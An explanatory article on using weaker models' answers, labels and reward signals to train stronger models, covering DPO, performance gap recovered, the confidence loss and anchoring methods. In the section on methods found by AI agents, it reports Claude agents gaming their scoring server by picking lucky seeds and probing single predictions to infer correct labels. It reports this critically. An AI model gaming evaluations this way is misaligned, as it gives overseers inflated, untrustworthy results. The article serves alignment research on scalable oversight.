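# How far preference data from weaker models transfers to stronger ones

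## What is transferred and how success is measured

In pre-training, a language model learns to predict text from a very large body of writing. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), it then learns to imitate example answers to prompts. Many developers then add preference training, which uses pairs of answers to the same prompt with the better one marked. People used to supply most of these marks, but language models now supply many of them and often write the answers too. Developers usually choose models stronger than the one being trained. Since 2023, some researchers have tried the reverse, using answers or marks from a weaker model.

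Small models are cheap to run, which is one reason to use them to produce preference data. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the preference data of Tülu 3, an openly documented family of models, using no model with more than 3 billion parameters (its adjustable numbers). This saved about $10,000 in fees for judgements from GPT-4o, a far stronger OpenAI model, and cut the computation for writing the answers to about 6% of the original.

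Preference data often stay in use after newer models have replaced the ones that produced them. UltraFeedback, a popular collection from 2023, contains answers from models such as Alpaca-7B and Llama-2-7B-Chat. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) includes it in a study of five widely used open datasets and reports results for the newer Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) used it to train Qwen3-8B in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*. UltraFeedback itself did not get weaker, but these newer models are stronger than most of the models that wrote its answers.

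*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) addresses a different worry, that people may no longer be able to tell a model's good output from its bad if it writes, for example, a million lines of very complicated code. Human judgement can steer a model as long as people can make that distinction. Nobody could test this with people and superhuman systems, so the OpenAI team used a small model in place of the human judge and a large one in place of the superhuman system. If weak judgements can still train a strong model well, people may one day be able to direct systems more capable than themselves.

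### One pair, and what a weaker model can supply

A preference pair consists of a prompt, a better answer (the *chosen* one) and a worse answer (the *rejected* one). In one pair from Geng and colleagues' data, the prompt is a word problem about how many cupcakes are left over. Dani brings two and a half dozen to a class of 27 students, a teacher and an aide; three students are off sick, and everyone present gets one. The chosen answer, from Qwen 2.5 3B Instruct, a small open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, counts 24 students and two adults and correctly gives 4. The rejected answer, from the 1.5-billion-parameter version, also counts 24 students but leaves out the adults and gives 6.

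The generator is the model that writes an answer, the annotator is the person or model that decides which answer is better, and the student is the model being trained, which here has 8 billion parameters. Before training, Geng and colleagues labeled the cupcake answers without an annotator. They marked the larger model's answer as better in every pair, assuming it usually would be. When they had GPT-4o judge the same data, its choices matched these labels 80.5% of the time.

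A weaker model can write the answers, as it did here, or just label which answer in a pair is better. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) describes Tao and Li's version of the second set-up, in which a weak model learns from labelled pairs and then labels more pairs, and a stronger model trains on the result.

A third possibility is a learned signal, extracted from preference data by training, that can score new answers. The usual form is a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number for how good the answer is. A second model, the policy, then learns to write more answers that score well. *Weak-to-Strong Preference Optimization* (Zhu, He and colleagues, 2024) uses a less obvious form. It measures how far preference training raised or lowered a weak model's probability for a given answer, then trains a stronger model to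 shift its probabilities in the same pattern. Qwen2-7B-Instruct went from 39.70 to 49.60 on Arena-Hard, a benchmark that reports how often a model's answers beat those of an older GPT-4. The method needs no preference pairs, and it worked even with a set of rejected answers as training text, so the quality of the writing can hardly be what transferred.

A result about one of these three things (answers, labels or learned signals) is therefore poor evidence about the other two. *DCRM* (Huang and Goyal, 2025) changed the labels while keeping the answers fixed. Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B each wrote one answer per prompt, and a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model trained on the pairs. (Both generators were larger than this student, but the point about labels doesn't depend on that.) When a reward model chose the labels, it preferred Gemma's answer about 70% of the time, and the student's length-corrected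 win rate on AlpacaEval, a chat benchmark, rose from 14.15 to 20.01. When Gemma, the stronger generator, was always labeled as better, the win rate fell to 10.31. Huang and Goyal's explanation is that the student learned consistent stylistic differences between the generators, such as in their use of emojis. On Arena-Hard, however, always preferring Gemma did slightly better than using the reward model's labels, 14.94 against 13.61, so whether it hurts the student depends on the benchmark.

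Geng and colleagues also labelled answers by a blanket rule, but it did no such harm with their pair of generators. Their student averaged 63.4 over eleven benchmarks with this size rule and 62.9 with GPT-4o's labels on the same answers.

Researchers mostly grade a reward model by accuracy, the share of pairs in which it gives the better answer the higher score. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved that accuracy alone doesn't determine how fast a policy learns from a reward model. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, but a policy learns from the differences between the scores of answers it is likely to write. If those scores are close together, training is very slow even when every answer is in the right order. Different policies write different answers, so the same reward model can separate one policy's answers well and another's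 hardly at all. Burns and colleagues measured only the accuracy of their reward models and trained no policy on them, so their results don't show how well a policy would have done.

### What the training compares

Most work on preference pairs rests on a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. For a prompt $x$ and two answers $y_1$ and $y_2$, the Bradley–Terry model gives the probability that a judge prefers the first:

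$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big)$$

The reward $r(x,y)$ is a number for the quality of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, the sign $\succ$ means "beats", and $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The predicted probability depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so rewards of 2 and 1 give the first answer a 73% chance of winning, as do rewards of 9 and 8. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) states the general rule that adding an amount that depends only on the prompt to every reward leaves the predicted preferences unchanged. Reward models commonly train on this formula by adjusting their scores until the chosen answers beat the rejected ones with high probability. Their scores rank answers to the same prompt but do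 not measure quality on an absolute scale.

Rafailov and colleagues then did away with the separate reward model. In direct preference optimization (DPO), the student's own probabilities take its place. The method starts from how far training has shifted the student's probability for an answer $y$:

$$g(y)=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

The loss, which is the quantity that training drives down, sets the shift for the chosen answer against the shift for the rejected one:

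$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,g(y_w)-g(y_l)\,]\big)\Big]$$

- $D$ is the set of preference pairs, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over them.
- $y_w$ is the chosen answer (the winner) and $y_l$ the rejected one (the loser).
- $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the student, with parameters $\theta$, gives to answer $y$.
- $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ is the same probability under a frozen reference model, normally a copy of the student from before the training.
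- $\beta$ is a positive number that sets how closely the student must stay to that copy.

The fraction in $g(y)$ is the student's current probability for an answer divided by its original probability. The loss falls when the chosen answer's probability has grown by a larger factor than the rejected answer's.

The annotator's ordering is the only judgement used in the loss, which has no term for how good either answer is. At the first step the student and the frozen copy are identical, so both shifts are zero and every pair has the same loss, $-\log\tfrac12\approx 0.69$, whether its answers are both excellent or both poor.

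SFT has a simpler loss, with one answer and no comparison:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right]$$

The SFT loss falls only as the student becomes more likely to write the answer it is trained on. Suppose the student would have solved the cupcake problem more clearly than the 3B model did. SFT on the 3B model's answer pulls the student towards the 3B model's way of writing. DPO requires only that the student favour the answer 4 over 6 by more than it did before. The quality gap is how much better the chosen answer is than the rejected one. Geng and colleagues use the term "delta learning" for relying on that gap instead of on the quality of either answer alone.

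That the formula has no term for quality doesn't make quality irrelevant. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, worked out where DPO ends up if training fully succeeds and the chosen and rejected answers are independent draws:

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Here $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$ give the probability of an answer among the chosen and the rejected answers. Training favors an answer if it is more common among the chosen answers than among the rejected ones, so again only a comparison matters. But an excellent answer that no generator wrote can't be among the chosen ones. When Pan and colleagues raised the quality of the chosen answers but held the quality gap constant, the resulting students were better.

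### On-policy and off-policy answers

A weaker generator is also a different model from the student, which can matter apart from its weakness. Answers are on-policy if the student writes them and off-policy if another model does. Strictly, on-policy answers come from the student at its current point in training, but many papers also use the term for answers the student wrote once, before training. Everything a weaker generator writes is off-policy, but a weak annotator can label the student's own answers, which is another reason to treat the two cases separately.

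In *CroCo* (2026), a study of preference training across languages, EuroLLM-9B did better in 10 of 14 settings after training on its own answers. When trained on answers from the smaller aya-3B, it gained at most 1.7 points, and often its score stayed the same or fell slightly. The study attributes the shortfall to the origin of the answers rather than their quality.

A student model does not always score higher when trained on its own answers than on another model's. Huang and Goyal compared the two, using one reward model to label all the answers. Llama 2 7B scored 22.36 on AlpacaEval with its own answers and 15.89 with those of Gemma 2 9B, but the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model scored slightly higher with Gemma's answers, 24.57 against 22.80.

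Rafailov and colleagues had already expected people to want to reuse public datasets, and recognized that the frozen copy of the student might then be a poor match for the model that wrote the answers. When the original model isn't available, they first fine-tune the student on the chosen answers. If a weaker model wrote those answers, this step trains the student to imitate the weaker model before preference training starts.

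### Yardsticks

The simplest measure of success is how much the student improves from its starting point. Geng and colleagues' student averaged 57.2 before training on their best weak data and 63.4 after. A stricter measure compares the weak data with data from stronger models. The original Tülu 3 data, with answers from models of up to 72 billion parameters and labels from GPT-4o, raised the same student's average to 63.0. The two measures can disagree, because weak data can improve a student but still do so much less than data from stronger models would.

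Neither measure is sufficient for a reward model, which starts as a language model with a newly added output layer, so its accuracy before training means little. Burns and colleagues introduced another measure, performance gap recovered (PGR), which later work such as *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) also uses. Measuring PGR takes three training runs. First, a small model trains on correct labels and becomes the weak supervisor. Next, a large model, the student, trains on the supervisor's labels. Finally, a fresh copy of the large model trains on correct labels, and its score is the strong ceiling.

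$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{weak supervisor}}{\text{strong ceiling} - \text{weak supervisor}}$$

Burns and colleagues use the term "weak-to-strong generalization" for a student outperforming its weak supervisor. Suppose the weak supervisor gets 60% of a test right, the student 64% and the strong ceiling 80%. The student has gained 4 of a possible 20 points, so the performance gap recovered (PGR) is 20%. A PGR of 100% means weak labels worked as well as correct ones, zero means the student did no better than its supervisor, and a negative PGR means it did worse.

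PGR becomes unreliable when the supervisor and ceiling have nearly equal scores. Le and colleagues used Qwen3-1.7B as the supervisor and Qwen3-8B as the student on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset that contrasts safer with less safe answers. The supervisor scored 87.97% and the ceiling 88.05%. Two students, trained in slightly different ways on the weak labels, reached 88.79% and 89.20%, which makes their PGRs 1,025% and 1,537.5%. The supervisor and ceiling differ by only 0.08 points, or about one of the 1,222 test pairs, and both scores had standard deviations above 0.4 points across repeated runs. If the ceiling model had got two more pairs wrong, the same students would have had hugely negative PGRs. Their raw gains over the supervisor, which Le and colleagues also report, are 0.82 and 1.23 points and are far easier to interpret.

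PGR also doesn't account for the student's starting score. If the student in the worked example had been a finished model that already scored 70%, its final score of 64% would still give a PGR of 20%, even though it had dropped six points.

Here, improvement means that the student scores higher after training than before, or, for a reward model, higher than its weak supervisor. Harm means that it scores lower. Saturation is the point at which increasing some ingredient, such as the amount of data or the quality gap, stops adding to the gain, which may already be large. A student that gains two points where stronger data would have brought six has still improved. Each term applies only to a given test. Geng and colleagues' student gained 6.2 points on average, but its score on HumanEval, a programming benchmark, fell from 86.2 to 84.4.

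## Weak labels for strong reward models

Most later work on weak labels takes its three-model design, with a supervisor, a student and a strong ceiling, from the 2023 experiments by Burns and colleagues at OpenAI. They had an unusually wide range of models to choose from. All were pre-trained-only models from the GPT-4 family, and the largest had taken about ten million times as much computation to train as the smallest. Names such as "GPT-2-level" describe roughly how capable a model was, and the released GPT-2 was not among them.

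The team used 22 public language benchmarks, converted to yes-or-no questions; chess puzzles, in which the model had to name the best move; and the human comparisons that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT's reward models. In the ChatGPT experiment, the supervisor learned from half of the comparisons and labeled the other half. It gave each pair a Bradley–Terry probability instead of just picking a winner, so a near-tie affected the student differently from a clear win.

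When the student simply trained on the weak labels, the performance gap recovered (PGR) looked like this:

| Task | PGR | As the student grows |
|---|---|---|
| Language benchmarks | above 20% even with very weak supervisors, often above 50% for the largest students | rises |
| Chess puzzles | near zero with the smallest supervisors, sometimes above 40% when the two models are close in size | falls |
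| ChatGPT comparisons | about 10%, almost never above 20% | stays low and roughly flat |

Student models outperformed their supervisors in almost every setting, including on the ChatGPT comparisons. In chess, though, some large students scored lower after training than before. Their pre-training text included games between good players, so they could already solve many puzzles, and labels from a much weaker model made them worse at solving them.

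### Why reward modeling lagged

Burns and colleagues list the poor reward-modeling result among their open questions, but their follow-up experiments narrow down the reasons. The distance between supervisor and student seems to matter little. PGR almost never passed 20% even when the two were fairly close in size. Nor did it help to cross the distance in steps, with the small model labeling for a slightly larger one, which then labeled for a larger one still. (In chess, where PGR was high over short distances and low over long ones, this "bootstrapping" clearly helped.)

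Overfitting accounts for some of the shortfall. When the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy on the human labels rose and then began to fall well before the end of the first pass through the data. The student had not yet seen any pair twice, so it can't have been memorizing particular pairs and was instead learning the supervisor's systematic errors. Stopping training when accuracy peaked would have raised PGR by about 5 points, but finding the peak requires human labels, which are unavailable under the experiment's assumptions.

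First training the student on the answers as plain text produced a larger gain. The team fine-tuned it to predict every answer in the comparisons, without indicating which ones people had preferred. This raised PGR by 10 to 20 points, even when the ceiling model got the same extra step. Combined with ideal stopping, it brought PGR to 30–40%, comparable with the results on the other tasks.

One explanation is that pre-training alone teaches a model little about what makes a good chat answer, so weak labels have little knowledge to elicit. The answers may also have leaked information, since some came from people or stronger models. Either way, developers normally build a reward model from a model that has already had supervised fine-tuning (SFT), so the 10% figure is probably too pessimistic for ordinary practice.

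### The confidence loss

The best-known remedy from the same work is the auxiliary confidence loss, an extra term that strengthens the student's own predictions, even where they conflict with the weak labels. For a yes-or-no question $x$ the loss is

$$L = (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{CE}\big(f(x),\, f_w(x)\big) + \alpha\,\mathrm{CE}\big(f(x),\, \hat f_t(x)\big)$$

- $f(x)$ is the student's probability for "yes", and $f_w(x)$ is the weak supervisor's.
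- $\hat f_t(x)$ is the student's own prediction after rounding: 1 if $f(x)$ is above a threshold $t$, and 0 otherwise. The threshold moves so that half of each batch rounds to 1, because the datasets had equal numbers of yes and no answers.
- $\mathrm{CE}$ is cross-entropy, a penalty that is smallest when the prediction equals the target.
- $\alpha$ is a weight that climbs from 0 to 0.75 for the largest students, or to 0.5 for the others, over the first fifth of training.

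The two terms amount to a single target, $(1-\alpha)f_w(x)+\alpha\hat f_t(x)$. Suppose the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 0.3 and the student gives it 0.8, which is above the threshold. Ordinary training pulls the student down towards 0.3. If $\alpha$ is 0.75, the target becomes $0.25\times0.3+0.75\times1=0.825$, and the student's prediction barely moves.

On the language benchmarks, this loss raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80% with the smallest supervisor and the largest student. With smaller students, it did slightly worse than plain training. In OpenAI's announcement, Burns and colleagues wrote that the method "still doesn't work on ChatGPT preference data", without giving a reason. The loss can only amplify what the student already predicts, so it needs a student whose predictions are mostly right. OpenAI's base models may not have met that condition for chat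 answers.

Weak labels have continued to do better on tasks with definite right answers. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) trained a small network to estimate from a weak teacher's internal activations whether each of the teacher's labels was correct, and kept only the labels with the highest estimates. With the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 as teacher, training on these labels raised Qwen3-14B's accuracy on multiple-choice knowledge questions from 79.4% to 87.1%, compared with 86.0% for unfiltered weak labels and 87.0% for correct labels. The network needs some correctly labeled examples from a similar task, and the experiments cover knowledge, mathematics and chess, but not preference data.

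### Testing the student on another dataset

A deployed reward model has to score answers unlike the ones it was trained on. Le and colleagues simulated this by training on one preference dataset and testing on others with the same broad purpose. For helpfulness they used Anthropic Helpful, HelpSteer3 and UltraFeedback, and for harmlessness Anthropic Harmless, PKU-SafeRLHF and RAIL. Llama 3.2 1B supervised Llama 3.1 8B, and Qwen3-1.7B supervised Qwen3-8B. Each supervisor was trained on half of a dataset with its original labels, then relabeled the other half for the student. For each training method, this gave 12 students and 24 tests on unfamiliar datasets.

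They report three differences in accuracy. Write $A_w(D)$ for the weak supervisor's accuracy on dataset $D$ and $A_m(D)$ for the student's, with $S$ as the source dataset, on which both trained, and $T$ as the unfamiliar target:

$$\text{raw gain} = A_m(S)-A_w(S)$$

$$\text{out-of-distribution gain} = A_m(T)-A_w(T)$$

$$\text{net transfer score} = \text{out-of-distribution gain}-\max\big(0,\,A_w(S)-A_m(S)\big)$$

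The net transfer score is the student's gain over its supervisor on another dataset, minus any loss relative to the supervisor on the source dataset. Results from SEAM, an earlier method in which the strong model writes the reasoning and the weak model picks the label, show why the subtraction is useful. A Llama student trained with SEAM on HelpSteer3 beat its supervisor by 9.95 points on Anthropic Helpful but trailed it by 15.67 points on HelpSteer3, for a net transfer score of −5.72. Whether a point lost on the source dataset should cancel a point gained elsewhere depends on where the reward model will be used, so the separate gains are still worth looking at.

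With plain training on weak labels, the student beat its supervisor on the source dataset in 9 of 12 cases, with an average raw gain of 1.2 points across all 12. On unfamiliar datasets, it beat its supervisor in 22 of 24 tests, with an average gain of 2.4 points. The student's lead was, if anything, larger on unfamiliar datasets than on the source.

Absolute accuracy did fall, sometimes steeply. The Llama student trained on HelpSteer3 scored 75.74% on that dataset and 54.42% on Anthropic Helpful, not much better than guessing. But an identical model trained on HelpSteer3's original labels scored only 60.98% on Anthropic Helpful. Preferred answers average 389 tokens (words or pieces of words) in HelpSteer3 and 56 in Anthropic Helpful, and their human preferences were collected in different ways.

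Le and colleagues separated the effect of changing datasets from the effect of weak labels. Averaged over the 24 tests, a strong model trained on the source dataset's original labels, which came from humans or GPT-4, scored 5.22 points below a strong model trained on the target dataset's own labels. The plainly trained student, which learned from weak labels, scored 6.37 points below. Most of the loss therefore came from changing datasets, and only 1.15 points came from using weak labels.

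These students also recovered much more of the gap on the source dataset than OpenAI's did. The PGR of the six plainly trained Llama students ranged from 32% to 146%. However, these students had already been through chat training, and their supervisors were only about 2 to 5 points below the ceiling, so their percentages are not directly comparable with OpenAI's.

A high PGR did not predict transfer. The 1,537.5% PGR was for Qwen3-8B trained on PKU-SafeRLHF with the confidence loss, and it was that high because the ceiling was almost level with the supervisor. On Anthropic Harmless, this student scored 63.19% and its supervisor 63.58%, a net transfer score of −0.39. That deficit is smaller than the variation between repeated runs, so it is better read as no transfer than as damage from training. The plainly trained student had a lower PGR but gained 1.35 points on the same test. The confidence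 loss beat plain training on six of the 12 source datasets and lost on the other six, which is consistent with OpenAI's experience on preference data.

#### Anchoring the student's representations

Le and colleagues suspected that training on weak labels shifts the strong model's internal representations towards peculiarities of the source dataset. Their method, representation anchoring (ANCHOR), penalizes the shift. A frozen copy of the strong model processes the same two answers as the student, and the loss grows with the distance between their hidden states, the lists of numbers that each network computes for every token:

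$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{weak}}+\lambda\sum_{y\in\{y_1,y_2\}}\frac{1}{d\,|y|}\sum_{t\in y}\big\lVert h_t-h_t^{\text{frozen}}\big\rVert^2$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{weak}}$ is the ordinary loss on the weak labels, $h_t$ is the student's final-layer hidden state at token $t$, $d$ is the number of entries in $h_t$, $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the answer, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. In direct preference optimization (DPO), the frozen copy supplies output probabilities instead. The weakest of the three penalties tested, $\lambda=10^{-4}$, worked best. Stronger ones kept the student from learning the preference task.

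The table below lists accuracies in percent, including the best-known successes and failures. The last column shows the accuracy of a strong model trained on the source dataset's original labels.

| Student and source → test | Weak supervisor | Plain | Confidence loss | ANCHOR | Original labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, HelpSteer3 → HelpSteer3 | 74.03 | 75.74 | 71.91 | 77.60 | 79.34 |
| Llama, HelpSteer3 → Anthropic Helpful | 52.96 | 54.42 | 61.02 | 61.15 | 60.98 |
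| Qwen, HelpSteer3 → HelpSteer3 | 75.74 | 72.68 | 73.44 | 76.07 | 79.23 |
| Qwen, HelpSteer3 → Anthropic Helpful | 59.43 | 59.39 | 57.85 | 56.82 | 58.40 |
| Qwen, PKU-SafeRLHF → Anthropic Harmless | 63.58 | 64.93 | 63.19 | 65.01 | 64.53 |

Anchored students beat their supervisors in 23 of the 24 tests on unfamiliar data, and their average shortfall against a model trained on the target dataset shrank from 6.37 points to 5.45. The exception was Qwen3-8B trained on HelpSteer3 and tested on Anthropic Helpful, which scored 2.61 points below the weak supervisor and also below the plainly trained student. Changing the penalty or the layer didn't fix this. The Qwen model trained on HelpSteer3's original labels also scored below the weak supervisor, so poor labels can't be the whole reason. Perhaps some of the qualities preferred in HelpSteer3 are wrong for Anthropic Helpful, and the larger model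 learned them more thoroughly.

These results all measure accuracy on fixed pairs. In a small test closer to actual use, Le and colleagues had Llama reward models pick the best of four answers to UltraFeedback prompts. After training on HelpSteer3, the anchored model picked the top answer 48.86% of the time and the plain model 45.17%. They did not train a policy with either reward model.

### Methods found by AI agents

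In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues at Anthropic gave the problem to nine AI agents, all copies of Claude Opus 4.6. The agents had separate workspaces, a shared forum and a server that returned the PGR for any predictions they submitted. The weak teacher was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat and the student was Qwen3-4B-Base. The training pairs came from HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, and the test set also included pairs from the reward-model benchmarks RM-Bench and RewardBench 2.

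Two of the human researchers had spent seven days tuning four known methods on this chat data, and their best PGR was 23%. The agents reached 97% after five days, 800 combined hours of work and about $18,000 in computing and model fees. Starting each agent in a different, loosely described direction helped. Without this, they soon settled on similar ideas and reached only about three times the human result.

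The 97% needs some caution because the agents could submit as often as they liked, so they were in effect tuning on the test set. One tried many random seeds, kept the model that happened to score highest and used it to train the next generation. Agents also worked out correct labels by changing a single prediction and checking whether the PGR rose. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the team disqualified the cheating it detected. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) describes a later set-up in which a separate evaluator does the scoring and keeps the held-out data away from the agents.

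Better evidence comes from tasks that the agents had not worked on. The researchers applied the two leading methods to new datasets, changing only their settings. The best method recovered 94% of the gap in checking mathematical answers and 47% in checking code. The second recovered 75% in mathematics but made results worse on code, because it relied heavily on the strong model's untrained predictions, which were much less accurate there. But neither task involves preferences between chat answers.

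For a trial on a production model, Wen and colleagues chose a method that corrects the weak labels before the student trains on them. It works as follows:

1. The untrained strong model compares the two answers several times, with different prompt wordings and in both orders.
2. The method estimates how often the weak teacher errs, using the teacher's confidence, the strong model's margin between the answers, and whether the two models agree.
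3. Bayes' rule combines the weak label with the strong model's opinion into a new probability that the first answer is better.
4. The student trains on these probabilities. Its predictions then help to re-estimate the teacher's errors, and the cycle runs once more.

The method reached a PGR of 78% with the small Qwen models. On Claude Sonnet 4, with a chat-helpfulness dataset and Anthropic's own training system, the best configuration gained 0.5 points, which is within the noise. The strong base model's preferences between the production answers were too weak to correct the labels. Wen and colleagues suspect that they elicited those preferences poorly, because they had the model answer with a single letter, A or B, without reasoning first. Like the confidence loss, the method still depends on a strong model that can already tell which answer is better.

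Anthropic's announcement calls the method in this trial the agents' "most effective" one, but according to the technical account, it was the one that reached 78%. If the technical account is right, nobody has reported a production trial of the one that reached 97%.

### Whether small models err as people do

OpenAI's experiments use a small model in place of a human supervisor, but Burns and colleagues acknowledge that its mistakes may differ from a human's. A superhuman model trained on large amounts of human writing would be good at predicting what people will say, including when they are wrong. If people then labeled its training data, it could fit their labels by reproducing their errors. The student models in the experiments had no comparable training in imitating small models, and larger students agreed less with their supervisors' mistakes. The results may therefore overstate how well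 human supervision would work.

They tested an extreme case on the language benchmarks by adding a sentence to each prompt that gave the weak model's label, so the strong model could imitate its supervisor by copying the label. Average PGR fell from about 20% to 0.2%. With the confidence loss, it fell from about 80% to 4.6%.

Another experiment used artificial labels with exactly as many errors as the real weak labels. Students often kept improving throughout training when the errors were random, but quickly learned the errors when they followed a simple rule, such as mislabeling the longest examples. Two equally accurate annotators can therefore differ greatly in how well they supervise a student.

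Evidence from naturally occurring errors supports the same conclusion. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that weak-to-strong training produced smaller gains on tasks where the supervisor's mistakes were more similar to those the student made before training, with a correlation of −0.85. The correlation shrinks to −0.35 after controlling for differences in accuracy between the two models.

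Burns and colleagues reply that their design removes one large mismatch in earlier work, where people supervised models weaker than themselves, and that later experiments can remove others. They suggest having third-grade children label data for a strong model to check whether the results look similar.

"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" also addresses a related worry, that the GPT-4 models' pre-training data already contained human-level answers to many of the test questions. In one experiment, AlexNet, an old image classifier with 56.6% accuracy, labeled pictures for a newer vision model that had never trained on category labels. The newer model reached 64.2%, against a ceiling of 74.9%. This makes it unlikely that a student outperforms its supervisor entirely because it has seen the answers, but it doesn't address how the supervisor's errors differ from human ones.

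For reward models, the ChatGPT experiment also differs from oversight of a superhuman system in the kind of mistake it tests. In the experiment, the correct labels were people's preferences, and the small model's errors were failures to predict them. People overseeing a superhuman system would know what they wanted, but might not understand which of two answers would bring it about.

The objection is much weaker for a developer who wants labels from a small model because they are cheap, since the annotator then really is a small model and makes the kind of mistakes that these experiments measured.

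## A very small model as annotator

OPT-125M, an open model that Meta released in 2022, has only 125 million parameters, so using it as an annotator takes very little compute. In *Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment*, Tao and Li (2024) used it to label preference pairs for students of up to 13 billion parameters. Unlike Burns and colleagues, who stopped at reward models, they trained policies and evaluated their answers.

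Their main dataset was HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of human comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. They trained OPT-125M on one part of it, with SFT and then DPO. For each remaining pair, they computed how far DPO had shifted the small model's probability for each answer, and marked the answer with the larger upward shift as chosen. They then trained two identical students on these pairs, one with the small model's labels and the other with the human labels.

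A separate, larger reward model scored the results. With OPT-1.3B as the student, the average score rose from about 2.2 before any fine-tuning to 4.84 with weak labels and 4.63 with human labels. Over five random splits of the data, the averages were 4.81 and 4.67, with standard deviations of roughly 0.36, so the two were effectively tied. GPT-4's judgments also showed a tie, with the version trained on weak labels winning about half the time on 100 prompts for each of five students. For Mistral-7B, however, the weak labels led to a higher score than the human labels, 7.90 against 7.19, as did labels from two other tiny annotators.

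Using a larger annotator hardly helped. OPT-1.3B and Llama 3 8B, trained in the same way as OPT-125M, produced students about as good as OPT-125M's. GPT-4, which was prompted but not trained on the dataset, was a slightly worse annotator than OPT-125M.

### Which pairs the small model gets wrong

OPT-125M's labels matched the human ones on only 60.6% of pairs, while random guessing would match 50%. When Tao and Li instead flipped human labels at random until the same share matched the originals, the student's score dropped to 3.91. So the small model's errors must be less harmful than random ones.

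They fall mostly on close calls. Where the two sets of labels agreed, the chosen answer beat the rejected one by 2.27 points on the judging reward model. Where they disagreed, the answer picked by OPT-125M was on average 0.36 points worse, and getting such a pair wrong costs little. Random flips also reverse pairs with an obvious winner. (Burns and colleagues found that students resist random errors better than systematic ones. Both results can hold, since the damage depends on how easily the student learns an error and on how bad the error is.)

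On the pairs where the weak and human labels differed, the judge agreed with the weak label 44.3% of the time, so the human labels were still better by the standard used to grade the students. This explains why weak labels could perform about as well as human ones, but not why they would do better.

### Weighting each pair by confidence

If the errors sit among the close calls, an obvious next step is to make close calls count for less. Afzali, Jeon and Brbić, in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, call their version confidence-weighted preference optimization. It works like this:

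1. Take 30% of the human-labeled pairs and train a small model on them as a reward model, with a single score $s(x,y)$ as its output. The annotators were OPT-125M and Qwen2.5-0.5B.
2. Score both answers in each remaining pair and mark the higher-scoring one as chosen.
3. Turn the difference between the scores into a weight: $$C = 2\big(\sigma(s(x,y_w)-s(x,y_l)) - 0.5\big)$$
4. Fine-tune the large model on the chosen answers, then run DPO (or a similar method) with each pair's loss multiplied by $C$.

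Suppose the annotator's scores for two answers differ by 0.2. The logistic function gives $\sigma(0.2)\approx 0.55$, an estimated 55% chance that the annotator's label is right. The weight $C$ is then $2\times0.05=0.10$, which equals the estimated chance that the label is right minus the chance that it is wrong. With a difference of 2.0, the chance is 88% and the weight is 0.76. At the start of training, the second pair therefore counts more than seven times as much as the first in the student's update.

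How the pairs are weighted matters a bit. Using $\sigma$ itself, which only ranges from 0.5 to 1, as the weight lowered the average result for a 7B student from 72.7 to 69.4. Keeping only the most confident 30% of pairs also did worse than weighting all of them, and the best cutoff varied between datasets.

The annotators are still poor by ordinary standards. OPT-125M agreed with the human labels on 67.2% of harmlessness pairs, 65.3% of helpfulness pairs and 61.9% of the two combined. Its average across these three was 60.4% when it trained on a tenth of the data, and levelled off at around 65% once it trained on three tenths or more. Moving from a 0.5B to a 7B Qwen annotator added only about three points.

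Afzali and colleagues measured success by how often another reward model scored the trained student's answer above that of the same model after SFT alone, so 50% means that preference training achieved nothing. Over three datasets, three training losses and two students (OPT-13B and Qwen2.5-14B), human labels averaged 65.8%, unweighted weak labels 65.7% and weighted weak labels 69.1%. These are the results on HH-RLHF by size of student, in percent, with DPO as the training method:

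| Student | Human labels | Weak labels, unweighted | Weak labels, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 53.4 | 55.8 | 63.3 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 66.0 | 63.3 | 73.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 71.1 | 72.0 | 75.2 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 78.8 | 81.4 | 80.6 |
| OPT 1.3B | 71.5 | 66.7 | 69.9 |
| OPT 2.7B | 55.1 | 58.5 | 60.3 |
| OPT 6.7B | 56.1 | 62.8 | 67.6 |
| OPT 13B | 56.9 | 56.7 | 61.3 |

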